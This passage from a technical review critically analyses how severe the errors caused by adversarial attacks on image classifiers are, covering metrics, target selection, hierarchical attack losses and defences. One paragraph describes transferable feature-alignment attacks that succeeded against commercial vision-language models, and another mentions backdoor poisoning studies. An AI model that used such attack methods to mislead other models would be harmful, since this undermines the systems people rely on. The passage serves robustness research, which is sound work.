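Conversely, an errors-only average can improve because a classifier makes more mistakes. Researchers noticed this problem while working on training classifiers to make milder errors. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) observed that ImageNet networks had become much more accurate over the years, while the severity of their remaining errors had hardly changed. They measured severity by the average mistake (AM), the mean hierarchical distance between the predicted and the correct class over misclassified images only.

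They then compared several ways of using the class tree in training. Soft labels give the classes near the correct one a share of the probability that the network should learn to output. Hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE) gives less weight to fine distinctions low in the tree. An earlier method by Barz and Denzler teaches the network to place images of related classes close together. These are some of the results on a version of ImageNet with 608 classes and a tree of height 13:

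| Training method | Error rate | AM | Mean distance over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| HXE, weak setting | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| HXE, strong setting | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, strong setting | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| Barz and Denzler | 41.5% | 6.69 | 2.78 |

In the last column, a correct prediction has distance 0, so each value equals the error rate times AM, just as DM equals the error rate times errors-only severity. Standard training is the worst method in the table by AM but the best when correct predictions are included.

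Per 1,000 images, the standard network made about 316 errors and Barz and Denzler's method about 415. Suppose the second network made all the first network's errors and about 99 new ones. The new errors would need an average distance of 5.8 to produce the figures in the table. That isn't especially mild on a tree of height 13, but it would lower the average because it is below the first network's average of 6.97.

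Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, put this in general terms. Let one model make $m$ errors with a total severity of $d_h$, and let another make the same errors plus $n$ more with a total severity of $d_l$. Then

$$\frac{d_h + d_l}{m + n} \le \frac{d_h}{m} \quad \text{whenever} \quad \frac{d_l}{n} \le \frac{d_h}{m}$$

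The second model gets an equal or better average if its extra errors are no more severe than the first model's typical error, even though it does nothing better than the first.

They also showed that this happens in practice by retraining the networks and plotting how many errors each one made at each level of the tree. As they strengthened the tree's influence, the number of mild errors grew, while the number of severe errors stayed about the same. On iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of living things, this pattern was especially clear for soft labels.

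Bertinetto and colleagues found that soft labels with a weak setting lowered the distance over all iNaturalist images from 1.07 to 1.03 at the same error rate. But when Karthik and colleagues prepared the images differently, all the networks became more accurate and the gain disappeared. With the same setting, soft labels now had a distance of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for standard training.

Neither study involved attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to them. In the example of the ten tabby cats, one attack might change two labels to "school bus" and leave the other eight unchanged. A second attack might make the same two changes and also change the other eight labels to "tiger cat."

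| Post-attack labels | Error rate | Errors-only severity | DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| two school buses, eight tabby cats | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| two school buses, eight tiger cats | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The second attack does everything the first one does and more, yet its errors-only severity is less than half as high. Similarly, a defence could improve its errors-only severity by letting through many mild misclassifications, even if it stopped none of the severe ones.

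Karthik and colleagues recommend averaging over all images, which avoids the problem, and DM already does this. But such an average may add little information beyond the error rate. In the table of training methods, AM varies by only about 6% from lowest to highest, while the error rate varies by about 30%, so the error rate largely determines their product. Bertinetto and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between this kind of average and the error rate across the methods they tested. The organisers of the ImageNet contest had stopped using hierarchical distance years earlier because it ranked the entries in the same order as the error rate.

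DM is most informative when attacks have similar error rates, because a difference in DM then has to come from the severity of the errors. If CW changes 1% of the labels and PGD changes all of them, the difference in DM mostly reflects the difference in error rates. Errors-only severity is safe to use when the error rates are equal, because it then ranks attacks in the same order as DM. Filus and Żarski similarly suggest using their scores to choose between networks that are about equally accurate.

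Even together, the error rate and DM don't show how severity is distributed across the errors. If ten cat images are all misclassified as huskies, the error rate is 1 and the DM is 0.5. Both values are the same if five are misclassified as tiger cats and five as minivans. If the only concern is mistaking a cat for a vehicle, the first result is harmless, while the second is a failure on half the images. A histogram of the ranks, like the ones Karthik and colleagues drew for levels of the tree, would show the difference.

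## What happens when targets are chosen to make the damage as large or as small as possible?

In a targeted attack, the experimenter chooses in advance which wrong label the model should give, and therefore how severe the error will be if the attack succeeds. The same algorithm, with the same perturbation limit, can aim to make the model label a beagle as a basset or as a school bus. But the choice of target also affects how often the attack succeeds, so a method can look strong only because the experimenter chose easy targets.

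### Random, easiest and hardest targets

The simplest strategy is to draw the target at random from the wrong classes. This needs no measure of similarity, but some images get easy targets and others get hard ones.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wanted more serious errors than untargeted attacks tend to produce on ImageNet, where a network may only mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Their method aims at the class that the network considers least likely for the clean image:

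$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_y \; p(y \mid x)$$

It then takes small steps that raise the probability of this class:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y_{LL}))\right\}$$

The clipping keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Each step changed pixel values by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and an $\epsilon$ of 8 allowed ten steps. Kurakin and colleagues expected a well-trained network's least likely class to be very different from the correct one, so a dog might be classified as an airplane. Under this attack, the network misclassified most of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images even when $\epsilon$ was fairly small. They measured accuracy, which doesn't show how many images received the least likely label. In Ganeshan and colleagues' later test of a similar attack, many images didn't receive that label.

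Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of target matters. They attacked every wrong class and reported the easiest target (the "best case") and the hardest (the "worst case"), along with a random one (the "average case"). The names take the attacker's side and refer only to difficulty. Among handwritten digits, for example, one of the hardest changes was from 7 to 6. Attacking all 999 wrong classes of ImageNet would have taken too long, so they sampled 100. These are the success rates, with no limit on the size of the perturbation:

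| Attack and dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, handwritten digits | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| FGSM, ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated FGSM, ImageNet | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| CW, all three datasets | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(For ImageNet, the first column gives untargeted attacks, and the original table labels the last one "least likely".)

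One-step FGSM almost never reached a hard target, however large the perturbation. CW reached all of them, and the choice of target affected only how much it had to change the image. On ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average $L_2$ length of the perturbation was 0.32 for untargeted attacks, 0.96 for random targets and 2.22 for the hardest targets.

Target choice also strongly affects whether an attack transfers to another network. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, used 5,000 ImageNet images that four networks all classified correctly. To make the task equally hard for every image, they chose targets that held the same position in the network's ranking of classes. When the target was the second-ranked class, their best method got a network it had not used to predict the target in 38% of cases. The rate fell to 21% for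 the 10th class, 11% for the 100th, 5% for the 500th and 1.7% for the last.

The drop is much smaller for an attacker who can also query the network under attack. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search (2022)* describes such a method and tests it on 100 images with DenseNet-121. The method reached the second-ranked class every time, with an average of 1.02 queries, and the last-ranked class 97% of the time, with an average of 2.20.

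Even so, the second-ranked class isn't always the easiest target. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks (2024)* works out the geometry for a linear classifier. If the classifier currently predicts class $\ell$, the smallest change that makes class $t$ tie with it has length

$$d_t = \frac{z_\ell - z_t}{\lVert w_t - w_\ell \rVert}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the rate at which the most efficient change closes that gap. Similar templates make the denominator small, because a change that raises one logit tends to raise the other too. In the earlier example with two features, the templates were (3, 1) for beagle, (2, 1) for basset and (−1, 3) for school bus. An image with features (3, 1) has logits of 10, 7 and 0. Although school bus has the lowest logit, a change of length 2.24 is enough to make it tie with beagle. Basset needs a change of length 3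 to tie with beagle, and at that point school bus scores higher than both.

In a deep network, the attacker changes pixels rather than features. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that higher-ranked classes are usually easier to reach, but the formula shows why a class can have a high rank or a similar template and still be hard to reach.

### Fixed targets for each class

Filus and Cruz-Duarte object to choosing targets from a network's output for each image. The least likely class may depend on the background, other objects in the image or mistakes in the training labels, so it is hard to say why the network ranked it last. The target also changes from one network to another, so a difference in two networks' targeted success rates could come from the networks or from the targets.

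Gao and colleagues gave every image a target of the same rank, which reduces the differences in difficulty but not in meaning. The 500th class might be a teapot for one picture of a beagle and a wolf for another. The objection applies to comparisons of networks and attacks, whereas a real attacker who simply wants the easiest target has good reason to look at the individual image.

Filus and Domańska (2024), in *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of neural networks*, instead fix the targets for each class in advance. With $S$ for a class similarity matrix and $c$ for the ground-truth label, the most-similar (MS) and least-similar (LS) targets are

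$$\mathrm{MS}(c) = \arg\max_{k \neq c} S_{ck} \qquad \mathrm{LS}(c) = \arg\min_{k \neq c} S_{ck}$$

A look-up table stores both targets for every class, so every picture of a beagle gets the same two. The published code, iitis' *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of deep networks* (2023), can build the table from a network's templates or from WordNet's path or Wu-Palmer similarity.

A table based on the templates suits DM because DM normally uses the same ranking, so an attack that reached every LS target would score exactly 1. But the templates differ between networks, so the targets would again differ. WordNet gives every network the same targets, but its ties make the choice of the farthest class partly arbitrary. Filus and Cruz-Duarte therefore added tables based on language models.

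They call MS targets the best case and LS targets the worst case, again from the attacker's side. Carlini and Wagner used these terms to describe the outcome of an attack on many targets, but in a look-up table they are predictions, which may be wrong.

An MS table and an LS table together also cover only a small share of the class pairs an attacker could try. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* defines targeted risk as the probability that an attacker can build a successful example. It distinguishes the risk for one pair of classes, the risk for one target averaged over all starting classes, and the risk averaged over all pairs. ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of different classes, and the two tables cover at most 2,000 of them, so they can't give the average over all pairs.

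### An experiment with four similarity sources

Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested MS and LS targets chosen using BERT, TinyLLAMA, CLIP and WordNet's Wu-Palmer similarity. They attacked three ImageNet networks (EfficientNetV2-B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2) with CW, FGM, MIM, PGD and SPSA, giving 15 network-attack combinations for each table of targets. They probably used 884 of the 1,000 images in the NIPS 2017 DEV set, because all the minimum and maximum success rates they list are multiples of 1/884.

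The table shows the results over the 15 combinations, with MS before LS in each cell:

| Similarity source | Mean FR | Mean TSR | Mean DM | Highest DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.30 | 0.27 / 0.53 |
| TinyLLAMA | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.53 |
| CLIP | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.39 | 0.13 / 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.57 |
| Wu-Palmer | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.12 / 0.29 | 0.23 / 0.49 |

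For every source, the most similar targets were easier to reach, and the least similar targets led to more severe errors. Filus and Cruz-Duarte conclude that CLIP and WordNet are best for choosing a similar target, and that the language models, including CLIP, are better than WordNet for choosing a dissimilar one.

The averages combine attacks that behaved very differently, however. These are the ranges over the three networks and four sources:

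| Attack | FR, MS | TSR, MS | FR, LS | TSR, LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.09–0.47 | 0.10–0.47 | 0.01–0.24 | 0.01–0.24 |
| FGM | 0.87–0.93 | 0.04–0.27 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.00–0.04 |
| SPSA | 0.90–0.98 | 0.07–0.38 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.00–0.09 |
| MIM | 0.97–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 |
| PGD | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |

PGD reached nearly every target, near or far, and MIM reached most of them. The other three attacks seldom reached an LS target. PGD and MIM account for six of the 15 combinations, or 40%, which is almost exactly the mean TSR for LS targets. That mean therefore depends mainly on the choice of attacks, and including one more strong attack would have raised it considerably.

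The choice of target mattered much more for CW, FGM and SPSA. Averaged over these three attacks, TSR was 26% for CLIP's MS targets and 1% for its LS targets. The corresponding figures were 27% and 7% for Wu-Palmer, 14% and 3% for BERT, and 11% and 2% for TinyLLAMA.

Mean FR was slightly higher for MS targets than for LS targets, but this difference comes entirely from CW, which usually leaves the label unchanged when it misses the target. With the other four attacks, FR was about the same for both kinds of target, and sometimes slightly higher for LS. Filus and Cruz-Duarte's suggestion that a close target makes it easier to change the label at all is therefore supported only by the CW results.

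Even the CW result may reflect the attack's settings more than the choice of targets. Carlini and Wagner reached every target they tried on ImageNet, including the hardest, without capping the size of the perturbation. When they compared versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of the penalty weight and took 10,000 optimisation steps at each. An attack that reaches only 1% to 24% of LS targets probably used much less computation or less suitable settings. More computation might therefore remove much of the difference between MS and LS targets.

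### How remote were the least-similar targets?

When an attack reaches nearly every target, DM almost equals the targets' mean normalised rank in the network's own ranking. PGD reached at least 99% of the LS targets, yet no run in the experiment had a DM above 0.57, and a random class would score 0.5 on average. The classes least similar according to CLIP were therefore, on average, only slightly farther away than random ones in the networks' own rankings. Wu-Palmer's LS targets were no farther away than random ones, since their highest DM was 0.49.

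The MS targets were much better than random. By the same reasoning, those from CLIP and Wu-Palmer were, on average, no more than about 23% of the way down the networks' rankings. The sources' choices of close classes therefore matched the networks' rankings fairly well, but their choices of the farthest class hardly matched at all. This fits what Mopuri and colleagues found in GoogLeNet, where the template cosines of distant classes are so similar that their order may mean little.

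Errors with a DM near 0.5 can still be severe. The network might label a beagle as a volcano, which most people would consider about as wrong as any other remote label. The result means that DM, computed with the network's templates, can't confirm that an LS target is more remote than a random one. The experiment didn't include random targets, so it also can't show whether LS targets are harder to reach. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM reached only 2% of random targets on ImageNet, which is within the range for FGM and LS targets here. They used another network and different settings, so this only suggests that random targets may be nearly as hard.

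Differences between the sources are also small. Mean DM for LS targets ranged from 0.29 to 0.31, with standard deviations between 0.17 and 0.21. Much of that spread comes from the attacks, and every source was tested on the same 15 combinations, so it's fairer to compare the sources one combination at a time. TSR allows this comparison. To two decimal places, CLIP's LS targets were harder to reach than Wu-Palmer's in 11 combinations and equally hard in the other four. CLIP's targets thus seem harder to reach than WordNet's, but a difference of 0.02 in mean DM is weak evidence that the resulting errors are more severe.

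Filus and Cruz-Duarte estimate that LS targets can move predictions farther than MS targets by about a third of the ranking. The CLIP results support this, with the highest DM values for LS and MS targets differing by 0.34. The difference is about 0.26 for BERT and Wu-Palmer, and only 0.19 for TinyLLAMA because its MS targets were often not very close.

### Low scores and missed targets

An experimenter who uses LS targets wants the highest possible DM. One who uses MS targets wants a low DM that is still above zero, but failed attacks can also produce such a score. The lowest DM for MS targets was between 0.013 and 0.015 for all four sources. CW almost certainly produced these values, since it was the only attack that left most labels unchanged. Most of those images probably still had the correct label, so the low scores come from failed attacks rather than well-chosen targets.

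Failures also lower a source's mean DM for MS targets, so a source of unreachable targets could score well. That doesn't explain the advantage of CLIP and Wu-Palmer in this experiment, because they had the highest success rates as well as the lowest mean DM. But a test of MS targets still needs either TSR alongside DM or a DM computed only over images that reached the target.

For LS targets, DM counts severe errors even when the attack misses its target. This is useful for FGM and SPSA, which changed around nine labels in ten but reached CLIP's LS targets in at most 1% of cases. By a rough calculation, their six runs had a mean DM of at least 0.15 or so, above the average for CLIP's MS targets. CLIP's 15 LS scores add up to about 4.7, and the six PGD and MIM runs can account for at most 3.4 of that, since the maximum score is 0.57. The three CW runs changed few labels and can't have added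 much, so most of the remainder must have come from FGM and SPSA.

The missed images may not have spread evenly over the other classes. *Almost for Free (2026)* tests an untargeted attack that changes images with a small optimised filter. When the filter could change images only slightly, a ResNet labelled 39% of the successful examples "window screen". When it could change them more, the most common labels were "swing" (20%) and "mountain bike" (10%). An even spread over ImageNet's classes would give each 0.1%. This attack works differently from FGM and SPSA, but if their misses also fall mostly in a few classes, DM will depend heavily on where those classes rank. Listing the most common post-attack labels would show whether they do.

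### Predicting severity without images

Static DM estimates the effect of a table of targets before anybody runs an attack. It takes each class's target in place of the post-attack label and averages over classes instead of images. With $t(c)$ for the target of class $c$ and $r$ for its rank in the row for $c$,

$$\mathrm{DM}_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c=1}^{C} r(c, t(c))$$

Suppose a language model produces the LS table for the three-class network with templates for beagle, basset and school bus. The table correctly lists "school bus" as the farthest class from both dogs, but it lists "basset" as the farthest from school bus, although beagle is farther in the network. The normalised ranks are 1, 1 and 0.5, and static DM is 0.83. A table that matched the network's order would score 1.

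Filus and Cruz-Duarte computed static DM for all four sources and three networks. For MS targets, TinyLLAMA had the highest values, and CLIP and Wu-Palmer had the lowest. For LS targets, CLIP had the highest. The measured DM values followed the same pattern, and Filus and Cruz-Duarte conclude that static DM can partly predict a model's vulnerability before testing.

However, this agreement is partly true by definition. If an attack reaches every target and the images cover the classes evenly, measured DM must equal static DM. PGD came close to reaching every target on all three networks, and MIM did on two. In those cases, the agreement confirms only that the attack worked. The same agreement for FGM and SPSA would be more informative, because they usually missed, and the label of a missed image doesn't have to be near the target. An average over all five attacks can't show whether the agreement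 holds for FGM and SPSA.

Static DM depends only on the table of targets and the order of the template similarities, so it also doesn't measure how easy a network is to attack. If training on attacked images made a network much more robust without changing that order, static DM would stay the same while the success rate fell. Static DM is better read as how severe an attack would be if it reached every target in the table. This makes it a quick way to compare similarity sources and to reject a table whose supposedly remote classes are no farther away than random ones.

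### What else makes a target hard to reach

The direction of the change can matter as much as the similarity between the two classes. In a test on handwritten digits, Wei and colleagues got 9s classified as 7s in 94% of attempts, but 7s classified as 9s in only 21%. Similarity measures based on WordNet, template cosines or language-model embeddings give the same score in both directions, so they can't predict this difference.

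Some classes are also hard to reach from almost any original class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All (2025)* reports that targeted attacks on five CIFAR-100 networks succeeded 85% to 96% of the time when the target was "bicycle", but 15% to 27% of the time when it was "road". The suggested reason is that networks recognise some classes by colours or other coarse features that a small perturbation can't easily reproduce.

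This could distort comparisons between look-up tables. A language model might rate the same unusual class name as least similar to hundreds of others. If that class were as hard to reach as "road", the table would look like a demanding test for a reason unrelated to distance. Reporting how many different target classes a table uses, and the success rate for each of the common ones, would help rule this out.

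Studies of backdoors, which attackers plant by tampering with a model's training data, have found opposite tendencies in how attack success varies with the similarity between the original and target classes. In *Poisoning the Pixels (2026)*, which attacks models that label every pixel of an image, success was more frequent when the classes were similar, although the attacks could also make a model label a car as sky. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping (2025)*, success on CIFAR-10 tended to rise with the distance between classes, but the correlation of 0.42 was not statistically significant. A backdoor changes the model itself, so neither result transfers directly to attacks that change only the input.

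### Targets for models that describe images

Vision-language models take an image and answer in free text. They have no fixed list of classes, so researchers cannot pick an MS or LS target from a class ranking. Researchers can still measure how similar the original image is to a target image or caption, but some still pair them at random. *SGHA-Attack (2026)* pairs each of 1,000 ImageNet images with a random caption from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. It notes that the two are usually unrelated, which makes the targets hard. A success rate from this test therefore applies mostly to targets that are very different from the original image.

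In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked whether similarity was related to success. They used open image encoders to make the features of one image resemble those of a target image, then tested the result on 12 other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity between the model's descriptions of the attacked image and the target image at least 0.5 out of 1.

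On all 12 models, the original and target images had a higher average CLIP similarity in successful attacks than in failed ones, but the differences were tiny, from 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.015 for GPT-5.5. Across the six commercial models, the average was 0.475 for successes and 0.466 for failures. Jia and colleagues present this only as an association, because they sorted the pairs by outcome and did not deliberately vary their similarity.

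The 12 results also aren't independent if all the models were tested on the same attacked images, which seems likely. The scoring may have produced part of the difference, because an accurate description of the original image may come close to the 0.5 threshold if that image already shows something like the target. Scoring the unaltered images against the same targets would show how many pairs reach the threshold without an attack.

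## Can attacks and defences be optimised for severity directly?

A table of remote targets fixes one wrong label per class, even if other classes are just as remote and easier to reach. An attacker who wants any severe error can instead build class distance into the loss and let the attack find the easiest remote class. Defenders can build the same distances into training. (NetSat does neither, and DM only measures its severity afterwards.) Most of this work takes its distances from a class tree.

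### Three losses built on a class tree

*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) introduces three such attacks and tests them on iNaturalist-H, a set of pictures of 1,010 species. A biological tree groups the species into 72 genera, 57 families, 34 orders, 9 biological classes, 4 phyla and 3 kingdoms. Hierarchical distance is therefore 1 for two species of the same genus and 7 for species from different kingdoms.

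Ordinary untargeted PGD maximises the cross-entropy, which compares the correct class's logit $z_y$ with the logits of all classes. The lower hierarchical attack (LHA@$h$) compares it only with classes within distance $h$, and the greater hierarchical attack (GHA@$h$) only with classes at distance $h$ or more:

$$L_{\mathrm{LHA}@h} = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j:\, d(y,j)\le h} e^{z_j}} \qquad L_{\mathrm{GHA}@h} = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j:\, j=y \text{ or } d(y,j)\ge h} e^{z_j}}$$

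Any two different classes are at least 1 apart, so GHA@1 is the same as ordinary PGD.

In the earlier example, a six-class network gave a photograph of a beagle 60% beagle, 24% basset, 9% Labrador retriever, 4% tabby cat, 2% fire engine and 1% school bus. Suppose the distance from beagle is 1 for the other dogs, 2 for the cat and 3 for the vehicles. Ordinary cross-entropy gives basset 60% of the upward push on the wrong classes. LHA@1 gives basset 73% and Labrador retriever the rest, while GHA@3 gives two thirds to fire engine and one third to school bus. But GHA@3 doesn't hold basset down, so if beagle's logit falls quickly, basset may become the top class. The loss doesn't penalise this outcome, even though basset is only at distance 1 from beagle.

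The node-based hierarchical attack (NHA@$h$) deals with this by comparing whole groups. It cuts the tree at height $h$ and scores each group $G$ by the highest logit of any class in it. With $Y$ for the group that contains the correct class,

$$L_{\mathrm{NHA}@h} = -\log\frac{e^{m_Y}}{\sum_G e^{m_G}} \qquad \text{where } m_G = \max_{j \in G} z_j$$

Taking the maximum in each group is a faster substitute for adding up the group's probabilities. For the beagle at height 2, where the groups are animals and vehicles, both methods give the animals 97% (the maxima are 60 and 2). If basset overtakes beagle, basset becomes the highest-scoring animal and NHA starts pushing it down too.

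### More severe errors, but fewer of them

Jeanneret and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD to maximise each of the three losses on networks that had already undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images). With a perturbation limit of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, ordinary PGD cut one network's accuracy from 29.64% to 11.07%, but the average mistake (AM) stayed at 3.25. The attack caused many more errors, but the average error was no more severe. The mean distance over all images, counting correct labels as 0, rose from 2.29 to 2.89.

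The next table compares the attacks on a second, better-tuned network with the same limit. The experiment attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, so AM combines the errors caused by the attack with errors on the 69% of images that the network had already misclassified. The last two columns, calculated from the published accuracy and AM, separate these two groups of errors.

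| Attack | Accuracy | AM | Mean distance, changed labels | Mean distance, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.40% | 3.21 | – | 2.20 |
| LHA@1 | 14.64% | 2.98 | 2.0 | 2.54 |
| LHA@6 | 12.25% | 3.17 | 3.0 | 2.78 |
| PGD | 12.33% | 3.20 | 3.2 | 2.81 |
| GHA@3 | 15.07% | 3.33 | 3.8 | 2.83 |
| GHA@6 | 18.42% | 3.33 | 4.0 | 2.72 |
| NHA@1 | 15.12% | 3.38 | 4.1 | 2.87 |
| NHA@3 | 16.39% | 3.41 | 4.3 | 2.85 |
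| NHA@6 | 23.12% | 3.36 | 4.6 | 2.58 |

NHA caused the most severe errors. Jeanneret and colleagues' own comparison also counts only changed labels, and in it NHA's average mistake was 0.86 to 1.67 levels higher than PGD's. But NHA changed fewer labels, with NHA@6 changing 8% and PGD 19%.

Over all images, the two effects nearly cancel. The mean distance for NHA@1 is only 2% higher than for PGD, and for NHA@6 it is 8% lower. So these attacks mostly trade frequency for severity. That can still benefit an attacker who gains only from errors between kingdoms, which NHA@6 aims for, but the mean doesn't show how many labels changed kingdom. An attacker could also run both PGD and NHA on every image and keep the more distant label, which would give a mean distance at least as high as either attack alone.

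LHA@1 considers only species of the same genus, about 13 on average, yet it reduced accuracy almost as much as PGD did. Very mild errors are therefore enough to produce most of the accuracy loss that an ordinary attack causes on this network.

Attacking only correctly classified images also understates the possible damage, because an attacker can make an existing error worse. Jeanneret and colleagues tested this by adding NHA@3 to AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. They attacked every image that the network had placed in the right taxonomic order, even if the species was already wrong. At the same limit, accuracy was 16.65%, about the same as for NHA@3, but AM rose from 3.41 to 4.32. The mean distance over all images was 3.60, 28% above PGD's. Since accuracy hardly changed, most of the increase over NHA@3 probably came from images that were already misclassified.

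### Crossing from one coarse group to another

*Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) focuses on errors that move an image out of its superclass, the broader group its class belongs to. It gives the example of a driverless car, for which mistaking a Persian cat for a Siamese cat hardly matters, but mistaking a cat for a minimum-speed sign could cause an accident. The paper compares 20 ways of changing both an image's class and its superclass, 19 of them new.

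The attack by Ma and colleagues, which tries each label outside the correct group in turn, shows that an ordinary attack can understate how severe the errors could be. Coarse accuracy is the share of images whose label stays in the correct group. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8, a network with standard training kept a coarse accuracy of 80% under untargeted PGD but 0% under this attack. Untargeted PGD had left most images in the correct group only because its objective doesn't specifically favour moving them out. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 87% and 72%.

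Deciding on the coarse group first doesn't by itself make a classifier safer. Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, built a classifier of this kind from 393 ImageNet classes. A first network sorted images into eight groups, such as bird, dog and vehicle, with 96% accuracy, and a separate network for each group then chose the exact class. Versions of PGD and DeepFool aimed at the first network changed the group for all 1,000 test images. DeepFool needed a larger perturbation to change the group than to change only the class within a group, but it was still tiny, averaging 0.45% of the image's norm compared with 0.20%. The networks had no adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show how well a hardened first network would resist these attacks.

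A class hierarchy can also affect which perturbations an attack is allowed to use. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) measures the threat a perturbation poses and weights it by the WordNet distance between classes. Severity is then part of the constraint on the attack rather than part of its loss.

### Training from coarse to fine

Jeanneret and colleagues also proposed a defence, the Curriculum for Hierarchical Adversarial Training (CHAT). The network learns to distinguish the three kingdoms first, then the phyla, and so on down to the species, training on attacked images throughout. At each move to a finer level, the template of every new class starts as a copy of its parent's, so all the species in a genus begin with identical templates. The network spends the last 65% of training on the species.

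The table shows the effect on the first network described above. The middle row gives the results when the curriculum is the same but each stage starts with fresh templates.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean AM | Accuracy under PGD | AM under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 29.64% | 3.25 | 11.07% | 3.25 |
| Curriculum, fresh templates | 34.02% | 3.04 | 11.90% | 3.05 |
| CHAT | 34.11% | 2.98 | 12.15% | 3.01 |

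CHAT improves all four figures, but the gains under attack are small, at about one percentage point of accuracy and a quarter of a level on a seven-level scale. Copying the templates contributes little, because the middle row already has most of the improvement.

The gains may also owe little to better resistance to attacks. AM fell by 0.27 on clean images and 0.24 under PGD, so CHAT seems to make the network's errors milder in general. Under PGD, the network with CHAT still correctly classified 36% of the images it had got right when clean, compared with 37% for the network without CHAT. Its higher accuracy under attack therefore comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. In networks whose settings Jeanneret and colleagues had tuned separately, however, this share rose with CHAT, from 22% to 26% at a limit of 8.

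One variant divided the training time equally among the stages. Its clean AM was 2.97, almost the same as CHAT's, but its clean accuracy was only 26.39%. The two would look equally good on AM alone because, like any average over errors, it doesn't reflect how many errors there are.

CHAT kept its advantage under the stronger attack, the version of AutoAttack with NHA@3. It lowered AM from 4.32 to 4.21 at a limit of 4, and from 4.92 to 4.76 at a limit of 8. But at the limit of 4, switching from PGD to this attack raised AM by 1.12, about ten times as much as CHAT lowered it, so the measured severity depends far more on the choice of attack than on the choice between these two training methods.

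### Separate networks for coarse and fine decisions

Ma and colleagues proposed a defence much like the two-stage classifier above, but with adversarial training for every part. Their hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) design has one network for the coarse groups and one for the classes within each group. For an image $x$, a class $y$ and its group $z$, it multiplies their outputs:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z \mid x)$$

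The idea is that a network that only has to separate animals from vehicles can use all its capacity for that boundary. Each part trains independently, either on attacked images alone or with TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for a clean image and for the attacked version.

This table gives coarse accuracy under the attack that tries every outside label, with a limit of 8. Each cell gives the single network's accuracy first and HAR's second.

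| Dataset | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2 groups) | 72.0% / 79.5% | 79.8% / 81.2% |
| 25 classes from CIFAR-100 (5 groups) | 42.2% / 52.3% | 48.0% / 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 groups) | 24.0% / 24.4% | 28.8% / 28.9% |

The gains of 7 to 11 points in three of the first four comparisons are substantial, but they practically disappear on the full CIFAR-100. That test used 1,000 images, so the differences amount to four images and one image. Ma and colleagues describe HAR's improvement as significant on CIFAR-100 as well, but these differences don't support that. HAR's 21 small networks also have about four times as many parameters as the single network they replace, and with adversarial training their accuracy on clean images was 48.5%, compared with 58.6% for the single network.

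Even the attack that tries every label outside the image's coarse class may be too weak, because each attempt counts as a success only if the model predicts the exact target label. If the target for a frog image is "truck" and the model predicts "ship", the attempt counts as a failure even though the model has mistaken a frog for a vehicle. Coarse accuracy under attack could therefore be lower than reported.

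The best way to attack HAR also depends on how it was trained. With standard training on CIFAR-100, an attack on the coarse network alone cut coarse accuracy to 0%, while an attack on the whole system cut it to 3.3%. With adversarial training, the attack on the whole system was stronger, cutting coarse accuracy to 24.4%, compared with 30.0% for the attack on the coarse network alone. A thorough test would try both attacks on each image.

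### Defences that withstand only the weaker attack

Ma and colleagues also tried two simpler defences that use the groups to train a single network. Both looked good under untargeted PGD but failed under the researchers' stronger attack.

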